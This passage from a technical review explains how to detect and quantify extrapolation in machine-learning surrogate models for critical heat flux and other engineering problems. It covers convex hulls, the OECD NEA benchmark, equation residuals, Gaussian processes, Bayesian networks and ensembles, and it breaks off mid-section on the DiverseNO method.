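Density has weaknesses too. The calculation usually gives every rescaled input equal weight, though the boiling limit may depend strongly on one and hardly at all on another. Models also differ in how much accuracy they lose where training data are sparse. *A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026), on the buckling of thin shells, sorted test errors by distance to the nearest training data. It found its combined model less sensitive to sparsity than a random forest, which averages many decision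 trees, so one distance threshold would not suit both.

### Changes that the inputs do not record

These checks use only the variables the model receives. Many boiling models use the tube's diameter and heated length, the pressure, the mass flux and the quality, which is roughly the share of the flow's mass that is vapour. Two tubes can match on all five variables while one is heated evenly and the other mostly near the outlet, and every check then gives the same result for both.

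Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data*. They trained a neural network with those five inputs on evenly heated tubes, and it predicted other evenly heated tubes fairly accurately. Its accuracy dropped significantly on unevenly heated tubes, although their pressures and flows covered nearly the same range. The error of an older lookup table rose from about 20% to 36%, even with a correction for uneven heating. The calculations used data from before the team corrected some entries, so the exact figures may change.

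No calculation on the five inputs could have given a warning here. The engineer would have to list what stayed constant in the tests, such as the heating pattern, the surface and the steady flow, and check whether each is the same in the plant.

### The critical heat flux benchmark

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's benchmark is a large test of how boiling models perform outside the range of their data. Its organisers gave every participant the same 24,579 public measurements from evenly heated tubes, then asked them to predict 560 measurements they had not seen. About 250 of the unseen measurements are outside the public range, 219 because the tube is wider than 16 mm and 34 because the mass flux is above 8,000 kg/m²s. The widest tube measured 37.5 mm, and the highest mass flux was 18,580 kg/m²s.

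*Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei et al., 2025) presents results for 48 models from 31 institutions, one more model and one more institution than in the earlier count. About two thirds were neural networks. Nearly all the others were tree-based models, which split the input space into regions at a series of thresholds and base each prediction on the values stored for those regions.

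The organisers compared them with a lookup table from 2006. The table gives the critical heat flux in an 8 mm tube for a given pressure, mass flux and quality, and engineers apply correction factors for other diameters (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*).

| Region | Points | Errors of the best models compared with the table |
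|---|---|---|
| Public data | 24,579 | Up to 3 to 5 times lower |
| Blind, inside the public range | About 310 | Up to 2 to 3 times lower |
| Blind, diameter above 16 mm | 219 | Up to 2 times lower |
| Blind, mass flux above 8,000 kg/m²s | 34 | No comparison, because the table ends at 8,000 |

Both the models and the table draw on the public data, so the blind results are the fairer test. The models performed well on blind points inside the range and significantly worse outside it, though some extrapolated reasonably well. Neural networks lost the most accuracy in the wide tubes. Tree-based models generally did better on the public data and also seemed to extrapolate better.

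A likely reason is that most tree-based models hold their prediction constant beyond the last threshold, while a neural network continues the slope it has learned. Holding the prediction constant would help only where the true boiling limit changes slowly. The ranking could easily be different elsewhere, since there are 34 points at high flow and all the blind data come from four sources.

The organisers also used the convex hull to grade how far each blind point extrapolates. They added the point to the data and calculated the increase V in the volume of the five-dimensional hull. The grade is

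$$L = V^{1/5}$$

A grade of zero means the point was already inside the hull. The fifth root turns a volume into something like a length, so a point that adds 32 times as much volume has twice the grade. In the nine-test example, where the hull is a flat area, adding the new point would increase the area from 3,500 to 13,125 in the table's units. The grade distinguishes slight from extreme extrapolation, which a yes-or-no check cannot do. But a point in an empty region inside the hull still gets zero, and a distant point can get a low grade if it lies beyond a narrow end of the hull.

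In another test, the organisers held four inputs constant, varied the fifth in even steps, and plotted every model's predictions. Where there were data, the models mostly agreed on the effects of flow and quality. They varied more on the effect of diameter, and differed widely where there were no data, even inside the public range. The measurements come from separate experiments with gaps between them, and models that fit the measurements about equally well can give different predictions in those gaps.

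These findings are preliminary. In late November 2026, OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* page still listed the final Phase 1 report for the end of the year. Phase 2, which includes uncertainty estimates, was due to start with a meeting in May 2026. Phase 2A covers unevenly heated tubes and ring-shaped channels, and Phase 2B will cover bundles of rods. The agency scheduled Phase 2A's draft specifications for November 2026, final specifications for March 2027, preliminary results for May and submissions for September.

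### From tubes to fuel rods

In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) applied models trained on tube data to 4,863 tests on rod bundles. They first compared the bundle conditions with the tube data. For models with four inputs, 67% of the bundle conditions were within the limits for each input, but only 49% were inside the convex hull of the tube data. The typical distance from a bundle condition to the nearest tube test was 0.69, compared with 0.024 between neighbouring tube tests.

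Diameter contributed most to the difference, but it is the width of the pipe in a tube and a calculated value describing the channel between the rods in a bundle. A distance check compares the two values as if they were the same quantity.

All this would justify a warning, and errors did increase. The best model, a network that corrects the lookup table, had a median error of about 7% in tubes and 15% in bundles. But the table alone had a median error of 23% in bundles, and five of the six learned models generally did better than the older methods. An engineer who switched to the table because of the warning would usually have got a worse prediction. A domain check can show that an input is outside the verified regime, but the engineer also needs to know how accurate the fallback is there.

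The hull was also a poor guide to which learned model to choose. Adding heated length as a fifth input reduced the share of bundle conditions inside the hull from 49% to 36%, yet the plain network had a median error of 18% with five inputs and 20% with four. The five-input network lost more accuracy relative to its performance in tubes, but its error in tubes was lower.

### Equation residuals

Engineers can also check a model's output against known physical laws. A surrogate for airflow typically predicts the velocity and pressure at every point in a region. Putting those values into an equation that the real flow must satisfy leaves a remainder, the equation residual. For a fluid of constant density, conservation of mass gives

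$$r = \frac{\partial u}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial v}{\partial y} + \frac{\partial w}{\partial z}$$

where u, v and w are the velocities in the three directions. The residual r should be zero everywhere, so a large value is a reason to distrust the prediction. NVIDIA describes a workflow that calculates residuals for mass and momentum, and some researchers use residuals to construct prediction intervals.

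A low residual is much weaker evidence. In steady heat flow through a flat wall with constant conductivity and no internal heat source, the temperature follows a straight line from one face to the other. If the faces are really at 300 and 400 °C, a prediction that runs straight from 300 to 350 °C has a residual of exactly zero but is wrong by 50 °C at the hot face. Any straight line satisfies the equation, so the boundary conditions are needed to determine which one is correct.

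Even with the right boundary temperatures, the size of the residual does not directly give the size of the error. If the second derivative of the temperature is off by a constant r across a wall of thickness L, the largest temperature error is

$$\frac{|r|L^{2}}{8}$$

so the same residual means four times the error in a wall twice as thick.

NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification* guide adds that training data often have nonzero residuals, which makes the residual a weaker signal. Even a surrogate that reproduced such data perfectly would have a nonzero residual, so there is no obvious threshold. The equation may also be incomplete, like the simplified ice equations behind the glacier surrogate.

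A boiling model that returns a single number offers less to check, since there is no field to put into a flow equation. There is still a heat balance for an evenly heated tube, which Furlong, Zhao and colleagues use in their work on the public data. Rearranged, it gives the inlet condition that a prediction implies:

$$\Delta h_{\text{in}} = \frac{4qL}{GD} - x\,h_{fg}$$

Here Δh_in is the heat needed to bring each kilogram of incoming water to boiling, q is the predicted critical heat flux, L the heated length, G the mass flux, D the diameter, x the quality at the outlet and h_fg the heat needed to vaporise a kilogram of water. Take a tube 1 m long and 8 mm in diameter at 10 megapascals, with a mass flux of 2,000 kg/m²s and an outlet quality of 0.1. A prediction above about 6.1 megawatts per square metre would require the incoming water to be colder than 0 °C, so the engineer can reject it.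 But a prediction of 5 megawatts per square metre would pass this check even if the true value were 3.

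## Bayesian error bars

A distance check can show that an input is unusual, but not how wrong the prediction may be. Bayesian methods are meant to estimate that error by treating the model itself as uncertain. An engineer starts with a range of possible models, uses the measurements to narrow that range, and takes the spread of the remaining models' predictions as part of the error bar.

### From prior to prediction

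The starting point is the prior, p(θ), which gives the probability of each setting θ of the model's parameters before any data. The parameters may be the weights of a neural network or the coefficients of a discovered equation. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the measurements D if θ were right. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each setting given the data:

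$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. To predict an outcome y* under new conditions x*, the engineer averages over all the settings, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

A 95% prediction interval is a range that contains 95% of this distribution.

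In the earlier example, three equally plausible settings predict critical heat fluxes of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.4 megawatts per square metre, each with a scatter of 0.2. Suppose a new test under the same conditions gives 3.4. The probability of the third setting rises from 33% to 85%, and those of the first two fall to 4% and 11%. The epistemic variance drops from about 0.047 to 0.024.

Suppose repeated tests had given 2.0 instead. The posterior would settle almost entirely on the setting that predicts 2.9, because that is the closest of the three. The epistemic variance would fall almost to zero while the prediction was still off by 0.9. The epistemic variance does not include this model-form error, so the engineer has to find it by comparing the predictions with the measurements.

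### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process applies Bayes' rule to whole functions instead of parameters. The engineer assumes that the function's values at any set of conditions follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at two conditions. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

$$k(d) = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

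Here d is the distance between the two conditions and s² is the prior variance. The length scale l determines how far apart two conditions must be before their values are nearly unrelated.

The simplest case has a prior mean of zero, a prior variance of 1 and one noise-free measurement, f₁ = y. Let f* be the unknown value at a distance d from it, and define r = f* − k f₁. The covariance between r and f₁ is k − k × 1 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the measurement provides no information about r. Since f* = k f₁ + r, its mean and variance after the measurement are

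$$\text{mean} = k\,y = e^{-d^2/2l^2}\,y, \qquad \text{variance} = \operatorname{Var}(r) = 1 - k^2 = 1 - e^{-d^2/l^2}$$

The variance is 0.22 at half a length scale from the measurement, 0.63 at one length scale and 0.98 at two.

The same argument works for n noisy measurements. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, give the result as

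$$\text{mean} = k_*^{T}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^{T}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

where y now lists all the measured values, K holds the covariances between the measured conditions, k* holds those between the measured conditions and the new one, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. An interval for a new measurement, as opposed to the underlying function, needs an extra σ² in the variance.

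### Where the bar stops widening

Suppose that before any tests, an engineer expects a critical heat flux of about 3 megawatts per square metre, with a standard deviation of 1. One test at 8 megapascals gives 4.0. The table shows the prediction and its standard deviation at higher pressures for two length scales.

| Pressure (MPa) | Length scale 2 MPa | Length scale 8 MPa |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.88 ± 0.47 | 3.99 ± 0.12 |
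| 10 | 3.61 ± 0.80 | 3.97 ± 0.25 |
| 12 | 3.14 ± 0.99 | 3.88 ± 0.47 |
| 18 | 3.00 ± 1.00 | 3.46 ± 0.89 |

With the shorter length scale, the error bar widens quickly as the pressure moves away from the test pressure. This gives engineers the warning they want in units of heat flux, so they can use it directly in a safety margin.

But the standard deviation never exceeds 1, the value the engineer assumed at the start, and the prediction returns to the assumed average of 3. If the true critical heat flux at 18 megapascals were 0.5, the 95% interval of about 1.0 to 5.0 would miss it. The interval would be no wider at higher pressures, even if the error grew. Far from the data, the error bar is the engineer's initial guess, so its coverage depends on how good that guess was.

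Nemani and colleagues show the effect with a Gaussian process trained on eight noisy points from a sine curve. On test inputs between −5 and 5, its 90% intervals contained 95% of the values. When they extended the test range to between −15 and 15, the intervals became more overconfident. The intervals stopped widening a short distance beyond the data, while the errors could keep growing. They add that the method was designed for interpolation.

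The variance formula also includes only the test conditions, not the measured values. If a second test near 8 megapascals gave a very surprising result, the error bar would not widen unless the engineer re-estimated the kernel's settings or the noise.

### A length scale that is too long

The right-hand column of the table shows how a poor choice of length scale can hide extrapolation. At 12 megapascals, the longer length scale gives a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.99 for the shorter one. If the true value there were 2.5, the 95% interval from the longer length scale, about 3.0 to 4.8, would miss it, while the interval from the shorter one, 1.2 to 5.1, would include it.

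Software usually chooses the length scale by maximising the marginal likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under a given kernel:

$$\log p(y \mid X) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,y^{T}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\lvert K+\sigma^2 I\rvert - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term rewards a good fit, the second penalises complexity and the third is a constant. The calculation uses only data from the tested range. If the boiling limit changes gently within that range but sharply outside it, the calculation will favour a long length scale, and the error bar will widen too slowly outside the range.

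Many models use a separate length scale for each input. If an input's length scale is very long, changing that input has little effect on the prediction and barely widens the error bar. If engineers had tested only tubes of nearly equal diameter, the data would barely constrain the length scale for diameter, and a long one could give a narrow error bar for a much wider tube.

The standard method is also slow on large data sets, because the time needed to invert the matrix K grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Nemani and colleagues consider the method efficient only for fewer than about 10 inputs and 5,000 points. For the 24,579 public boiling measurements, K would have about 604 million entries. Engineers with large data sets therefore use approximations or neural networks.

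### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a network with thousands or millions of weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior and becomes accurate with enough of them, but it is usually too slow for large networks.

Variational inference is faster. It typically gives each weight its own normal distribution, q, and adjusts the means and standard deviations to minimise

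$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big]$$

The first term measures how far q is from the prior, and the second rewards settings that fit the data. Using q doubles the number of values to learn, since each weight now has a mean and a standard deviation.

The separate distributions ignore correlations between weights, which can make error bars too narrow to warn of a gap in the data. Suppose pressure and flow rose together in every boiling test, and a simple model has one weight for each. The tests might determine the sum of the weights to within 0.1 but their difference only to within 2. A prediction at high pressure and low flow depends on the difference, so its error bar should be wide. The best pair of independent normal distributions has a standard deviation of about 0.1 for each weight, which implies only 0.14 for the difference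 and makes the error bar about 14 times too narrow.

Nemani and colleagues found a similar problem in a test with 800 training points in two separate clusters. A network trained by variational inference was almost as certain in the empty space between the clusters as near the data, although it became less certain elsewhere outside them.

### Dropout and the Laplace approximation

Monte Carlo dropout needs even less work. It takes only a few lines of code, which explains much of its popularity. The software switches off a random selection of connections at each training step. It keeps doing so at prediction time, runs the same input many times, and uses the spread of the answers as the error bar. Under particular assumptions, this is a form of variational inference.

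The spread depends heavily on the dropout rate, the share of connections switched off. Take a model with a single weight w, so that the prediction is wx. With a dropout rate p and the usual rescaling, the standard deviation is

$$|wx|\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

At a dropout rate of 10%, the error bar on a model with a single weight is a third of the prediction, whether the engineer fitted that weight to ten measurements or ten thousand. Larger networks average over many connections, but the user still has to tune the dropout rate. In a test with two clusters of data, dropout gave low uncertainty to a group of points far from both clusters.

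The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. It finds the most probable weights, θ̂, measures how sharply the log posterior curves around them, and fits a normal distribution with covariance

$$\Sigma = \Big(-\nabla^2_\theta \log p(\theta \mid D)\big|_{\hat\theta}\Big)^{-1}$$

Sharp curvature means the data determine the weights well, so the covariance is small. For a linear formula with Gaussian scatter of known size and a flat prior, the approximation is exact and gives the same variance as the leverage calculation. For a neural network, it is only local and leaves out very different weights that might fit the data equally well.

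Error bars from Bayesian networks often widen outside the training range. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares a full network with a low-rank one, whose weight matrices contain fewer independent numbers. For the full network, the typical spread of the predictions was about 0.025 inside the training range and 0.048 outside it. For the low-rank network, the spread was about 0.047 inside and 0.094 outside. The spread roughly doubled in both, but the full network's spread outside the range was about the same as the low-rank network's inside it, so an engineer could not use the same cutoff for both networks to flag inputs outside the range.

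An error bar can also widen and still be too narrow. Airflow simulations often average out turbulence and need an extra formula for its effect on the mean flow. In *Bayesian Kolmogorov–Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures*, Eidi, Jigjid and colleagues (2026) learned such a formula with a Bayesian network. On flows like those in the training data, the network's uncertainty was calibrated, and larger bars tended to accompany larger errors. When they applied it to an unfamiliar geometry, the epistemic uncertainty increased, but not by enough to account for the larger errors.

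Haußmann and colleagues saw the same pattern in a one-dimensional toy problem with four methods, including a Gaussian process and a variational network. The methods' intervals had close to the stated coverage inside the training range, but none stayed calibrated when the test included points outside that range.

### When unfamiliar inputs get familiar features

A Gaussian process placed on learned features is meant to combine a neural network's flexibility with an error bar that depends on distance from the training data. The network converts each input into a list of numbers, its features, and the Gaussian process measures distances between these features instead of between the original inputs.

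This works only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs different features from familiar ones. Suppose the features of a boiling model depend on pressure and flow but not on tube diameter. A 30 mm tube then has the same features as a tested 8 mm tube at the same pressure and flow. The Gaussian process calculates a distance of zero between them, so it gives the untested tube the same narrow error bar. Researchers call this feature collapse.

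Training can encourage it, as van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, explain. Once the model fits the data well, the fit term in the marginal likelihood is nearly constant, and training can improve the total only by reducing the complexity penalty. For two data points with a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a covariance ρ, the determinant in that penalty is

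$$\lvert K+\sigma^2 I\rvert = 1.01^2 - \rho^2$$

For two training points with unit prior variance and noise variance 0.01, the determinant of the covariance matrix is about 1.02 if their features are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 0.02 if they coincide (ρ = 1). Training penalises a large determinant, so it favours features that lie close together. This compression can also move inputs outside the training data on top of the training points in feature space.

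Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the effect on images. They trained models to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles, then checked whether photographs of house numbers received higher uncertainty. One model classified 93.6% of the familiar images correctly, but the chance that a random house number had a higher uncertainty than a random familiar image was 49.8%, no better than a coin toss. Another version scored 95.9% on this comparison. Its features had to satisfy

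$$a\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where h(x) is the list of features for input x, and a and b are positive constants. The lower limit prevents different inputs from collapsing together, and the upper limit prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. The two versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

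The error bars also depend on how the software approximates the Gaussian process. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show this with a method based on random Fourier features, which replaces the process with a linear model. Trained on 1,000 points, it gave a wide interval in a region with no data. With a million points from the same distribution, the interval there was as narrow as next to the data, so adding measurements from the old regime had removed the warning outside it. Their own method, which summarises the data with a small set of artificial points, kept the interval wide.

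Nemani and colleagues report that some of these distance-based methods were much less well calibrated than dropout or ensembles in benchmarks. A method that detects unfamiliar inputs well may therefore still give error bars of the wrong width.

### Three kinds of error bar for dryout

Furlong and colleagues compared error bars from three methods in their study of the Biasi and Bowring formulas for dryout. The first was an ensemble of 20 networks, whose disagreement gives the error bar. The second was a Bayesian network trained by variational inference, and the third was a deep Gaussian process, which passes the output of one layer of Gaussian processes to another. They trained each as a plain model and as two hybrids, one per formula, in which the learned part predicts only the formula's error. A hybrid's error bar covers only the learned correction, because the formula has no uncertainty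 estimate.

With 7,350 training points, the results on held-out measurements were as follows:

| Model | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Average stated standard deviation | Miscalibration area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, plain | 1.9% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.068 |
| Ensemble, Biasi | 1.8% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 0.077 |
| Ensemble, Bowring | 1.9% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 0.082 |
| Bayesian network, plain | 2.8% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 0.051 |
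| Bayesian network, Biasi | 2.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 0.023 |
| Bayesian network, Bowring | 2.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.012 |
| Deep Gaussian process, plain | 6.3% | 9.4% | 2.0% | 0.174 |
| Deep Gaussian process, Biasi | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.8% | 0.156 |
| Deep Gaussian process, Bowring | 5.2% | 7.7% | 3.6% | 0.106 |

The miscalibration area measures how far the actual distribution of errors is from the one the error bars imply, and it is zero when the two match. A rougher check is to compare the third and fourth columns, which should be similar if the bars are the right width. They nearly match for the Bayesian networks. For the ensembles, the ratio of actual to implied error was about two, though a few large errors can inflate this ratio. For the deep Gaussian processes, it was between two and five.

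Furlong and colleagues prefer the Biasi ensemble, which has the lowest average error, and consider it well calibrated. There is a strong case for using the Bayesian networks to set a safety margin, since their error bars were much closer to the actual errors and their average error was only about one percentage point higher. When data were plentiful, hybrid models were about as accurate as plain ones with either method. The Bowring version of the Bayesian network was slightly less accurate than the plain one, although Furlong and colleagues conclude that the hybrids did better in every case.

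The hybrids had a clear advantage when Furlong and colleagues cut the training data to nine points. Each cell gives the average error, followed by the average stated standard deviation:

| Method | Plain | Biasi | Bowring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 35%, 24% | 6.1%, 1.9% | 6.4%, 2.7% |
| Bayesian network | 90%, 58% | 9.6%, 12% | 6.5%, 15% |
| Deep Gaussian process | 63%, 9.8% | 11%, 8.8% | 10%, 7.4% |

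The plain Bayesian network and deep Gaussian process both failed, predicting almost the same heat flux for every input. The Bayesian network's very wide error bars would have alerted an engineer, but the deep Gaussian process had a stated standard deviation of only about 10% when its average error was 63%.

The hybrid ensembles were accurate but overconfident, probably because all 20 networks correct the same formula. Their predictions can therefore be close together even where the formula is wrong and none of the networks has learned the right correction. A hybrid can also be less accurate than its formula alone. With nine points, the Biasi version of the Bayesian network had a larger error than the Biasi formula, which was off by 6.9% on average.

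### What the dryout results show about extrapolation

Before training, Furlong and colleagues removed every measurement outside the range in which both formulas are valid. They then shuffled the rest and split them at random. The test with 7,350 training points therefore measures interpolation, and its results do not show whether any of the error bars would widen at a higher pressure or in a wider tube.

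The nine-point test comes closer to extrapolation. Nine points enclose very little of a five-dimensional input space, so most of the test conditions were probably outside the points' convex hull. But the formulas were valid under those conditions and supplied most of each hybrid's prediction. Outside the formulas' range, the hybrid would have neither a reliable formula nor data for the correction. The results are good evidence that a hybrid can work with scarce data where its formula is valid, but not that it can extrapolate beyond the formula's range.

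One way to extend a model to new conditions is to collect some measurements there. In *A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains*, Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2025) do this for boiling in rectangular channels. They train a network on tube data, then adjust its features until a second network can no longer distinguish tubes from channels. This deliberately gives unfamiliar inputs familiar features, so distances between features would be a poor way to detect them. Finally, they retrain the model as a Bayesian network on channel measurements alone, so its error bars reflect data from the new geometry.

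The first test of the method used an artificial problem in which the relation between inputs and output changed by a known amount. With 75 training points from the new conditions, the method's average error was 6.7%, compared with 9.2% for ordinary retraining and 9.6% for a network trained only on the new points. With 500 points, the errors were 2.8%, 3.5% and 4.0%, respectively.

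## Ensembles and the disagreement between models

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task. The error bar widens as their predictions diverge. Engineers use ensembles widely because the method needs no posterior distribution and works with almost any kind of model. But the models can all make the same error, and then the error bar is narrow even though the prediction is wrong.

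### From several predictions to one error bar

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train several models, changing something each time, such as the random starting weights, the sample of data or the architecture.
2. Give every model the new input.
3. Use the mean of their outputs as the prediction.
4. Use the standard deviation of their outputs as the epistemic uncertainty.

A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017, is a set of neural networks that differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they receive the data. To vary the data as well, engineers can use the bootstrap, which gives each model a new sample of the same size, drawn with replacement from the original data. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct data points. The bootstrap also works for discovered equations.

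The spread between models does not include aleatoric uncertainty. To add it, engineers can have each network output a variance σ² alongside its prediction μ, and train it to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where y is the measured value. The first term penalises a variance that is too large, and the second penalises one that is too small for the errors. For M networks with mean prediction μ̄, the total variance is

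$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

This is the law of total variance again, with M trained networks in place of the posterior. Suppose five networks predict a critical heat flux in megawatts per square metre:

| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Its own standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

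The mean is 3.1. The squared differences from it add up to 0.40, and dividing by 4 gives an epistemic variance of 0.10, or a standard deviation of 0.32. The average of the networks' own variances is 0.041. The total variance is therefore 0.141, which gives a standard deviation of 0.38.

### How imprecise five models are

Five predictions are a very small sample from which to estimate a spread. If they follow a normal distribution, the relative error of the estimated standard deviation is about

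$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(M-1)}}$$

which is 35% for five models. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread runs from 0.19 to 0.91. Reducing the error to 10% would take 51 models.

An engineer can allow for this by using Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. If the true value behaved like a sixth prediction from the same distribution, the 95% interval for the epistemic part alone would be 3.1 ± 0.96, compared with 3.1 ± 0.62 from the usual rule of 1.96 standard deviations. But the true value may not behave this way, and a wider distribution does not correct an error that all five models share.

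### Why models disagree away from the data

Training forces every model to fit the same measurements, but it leaves them free to differ elsewhere. A model with two weights shows how this happens:

$$\text{prediction} = w_1 p + w_2 f$$

Here p is the rescaled pressure and f is the rescaled flow. The engineers raised them together, so the two were equal in every test. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Since the inputs are equal, both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

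Suppose the tests require the weights to add up to 2. A model that starts with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 ends with 1.5 and 0.5. Another that starts with −0.3 and 0.3 ends with 0.7 and 1.3. The two models give identical predictions for every test, but at high pressure and low flow (p = 1, f = −1) the first predicts 1.0 and the second predicts −0.6.

The spread at that point comes entirely from the starting weights, so it depends on how widely the software scatters them. Weight decay, a common training setting that pulls all weights towards zero, can also remove the spread. With enough training, it would bring both models to weights of about 1 each, and their predictions would agree for a condition that nobody has tested.

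Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, saw a similar pattern in much larger networks. Ten networks that differed only in their random starting points and training order had very different internal outputs. The last layer turned these into almost the same prediction for inputs inside the training range, but the predictions still differed for inputs outside it.

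### When every model makes the same error

Suppose each model's error has a typical size e, and the errors of any two models have a correlation ρ. Each error then consists of a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Averaging many models removes only the separate parts, and the spread measures only those parts:

$$\text{error of the average} = e\sqrt{\rho}, \qquad \text{spread} = e\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

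If each model in a large ensemble has a root-mean-square error of e, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.9, the ensemble average is still typically off by 0.95e, while the spread between models is only 0.32e. An error bar based on that spread is three times too narrow, and adding more models does not correct it.

In *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning*, Shmalo (2026) trained an ensemble of surrogates to predict the stress in a loaded plate. The ensemble included several types of neural network and a kernel method closely related to a Gaussian process. The errors of any two networks had a correlation between 0.86 and 0.96. The correlation between the models' disagreement and the size of the error was only 0.08, no better than the 0.10 found for an ensemble of similar networks.

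The shared error was concentrated at the two corners where the loaded edge meets the side supports, which is also where the simulation that produced the data is least accurate. One network's error stayed at 4.86% when the training set grew from 8,500 to 19,000 samples. Shmalo infers that most of the remaining error comes from the simulation data, though confirming this would require new simulations. If so, the error would also appear in the training data, so a variance output in each network could have covered some of it, but the spread between the networks could not.

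Using different architectures helps only if the shared error comes from the architecture, not from a wrong formula that all the models rely on, as in the pendulum example, or an input they all lack. For instance, if boiling models leave out the heating pattern, their predictions have exactly the same spread for an evenly heated tube and an unevenly heated one when the other inputs match.

### Why decision trees flatten

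Ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests, have the further weakness that the spread between the trees stops growing beyond their last thresholds, because each tree's prediction is constant there.

Suppose boiling tests end at 12 megapascals, where five trees predict critical heat fluxes of 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2 megawatts per square metre. With the other inputs unchanged, they predict the same five values at 18 megapascals, so the mean is still 2.1 and the standard deviation still 0.07. If the true critical heat flux there is 1.2, the error is almost 13 standard deviations.

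Trees can still disagree about an untested combination of inputs. At high pressure and low flow, a tree that splits mainly on pressure uses values from the high-pressure tests, while one that splits mainly on flow uses values from the low-flow tests. But moving further beyond the outermost thresholds does not increase the disagreement. In the critical heat flux benchmark, tree-based models seemed to extrapolate better than neural networks, so a model can be relatively accurate outside its training data and still give no warning when it is wrong.

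### An early test outside the training range

Mouli and colleagues tested ensembles of neural operators, networks that predict a whole field, such as the temperature along a rod, from the settings of a physical equation. Their main problems were the spread of heat, flow through a porous material, and a sharp moving front, as in melting. They also tested a sharp edge carried by a current and two-dimensional flow through a porous material. For each problem, they trained on 400 simulations with one setting restricted to a narrow range, then tested on values outside it. For heat, the diffusivity, which determines how fast heat spreads, ranged from 1 to 5 in training and went up to 8 in the tests.

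They compared an ensemble of ten networks with three cheaper methods: a Laplace approximation, dropout, and a single network with a variance output. Their main score multiplies a method's error bars σ by the factor τ that makes 95% of the errors fit inside them, then compares the average width with the average error:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\tau\,\bar\sigma-\bar e}{e_{\max}-\bar e}$$

Here σ̄ is the average error bar, ē the average error and e_max the largest error. A score near 0 means wider bars accompany larger errors, and a score of 1 or more means the widths are unrelated to the errors. Because of the rescaling, bars that are all ten times too narrow get the same score as bars of the right width. The table therefore also gives the calibration error, the typical gap between stated and actual coverage. All results are for heat.

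| Method | Score, inside range | Score, diffusivity 7–8 | Calibration error, inside range | Calibration error, diffusivity 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Single network with variance output | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| DiverseNO | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

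The methods that need less compute failed even just outside the training range, with scores between 0.86 and 1.17 for diffusivities of 5 to 6. The ensemble's error bars still indicated where the errors were largest, even at diffusivities of 7 to 8. Its root-mean-square error there was about 25 times larger than inside the range, and its calibration error nearly tripled. An engineer could have used the ensemble's spread to choose which predictions to check, but not to set a 95% safety margin.

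### Forcing models to differ

The last row of the table is a cheaper variant that Mouli and colleagues designed. DiverseNO is a single network with ten output heads, which share every layer except the last. Heads that share so much tend to agree, so the training objective rewards differences between their weights θ:

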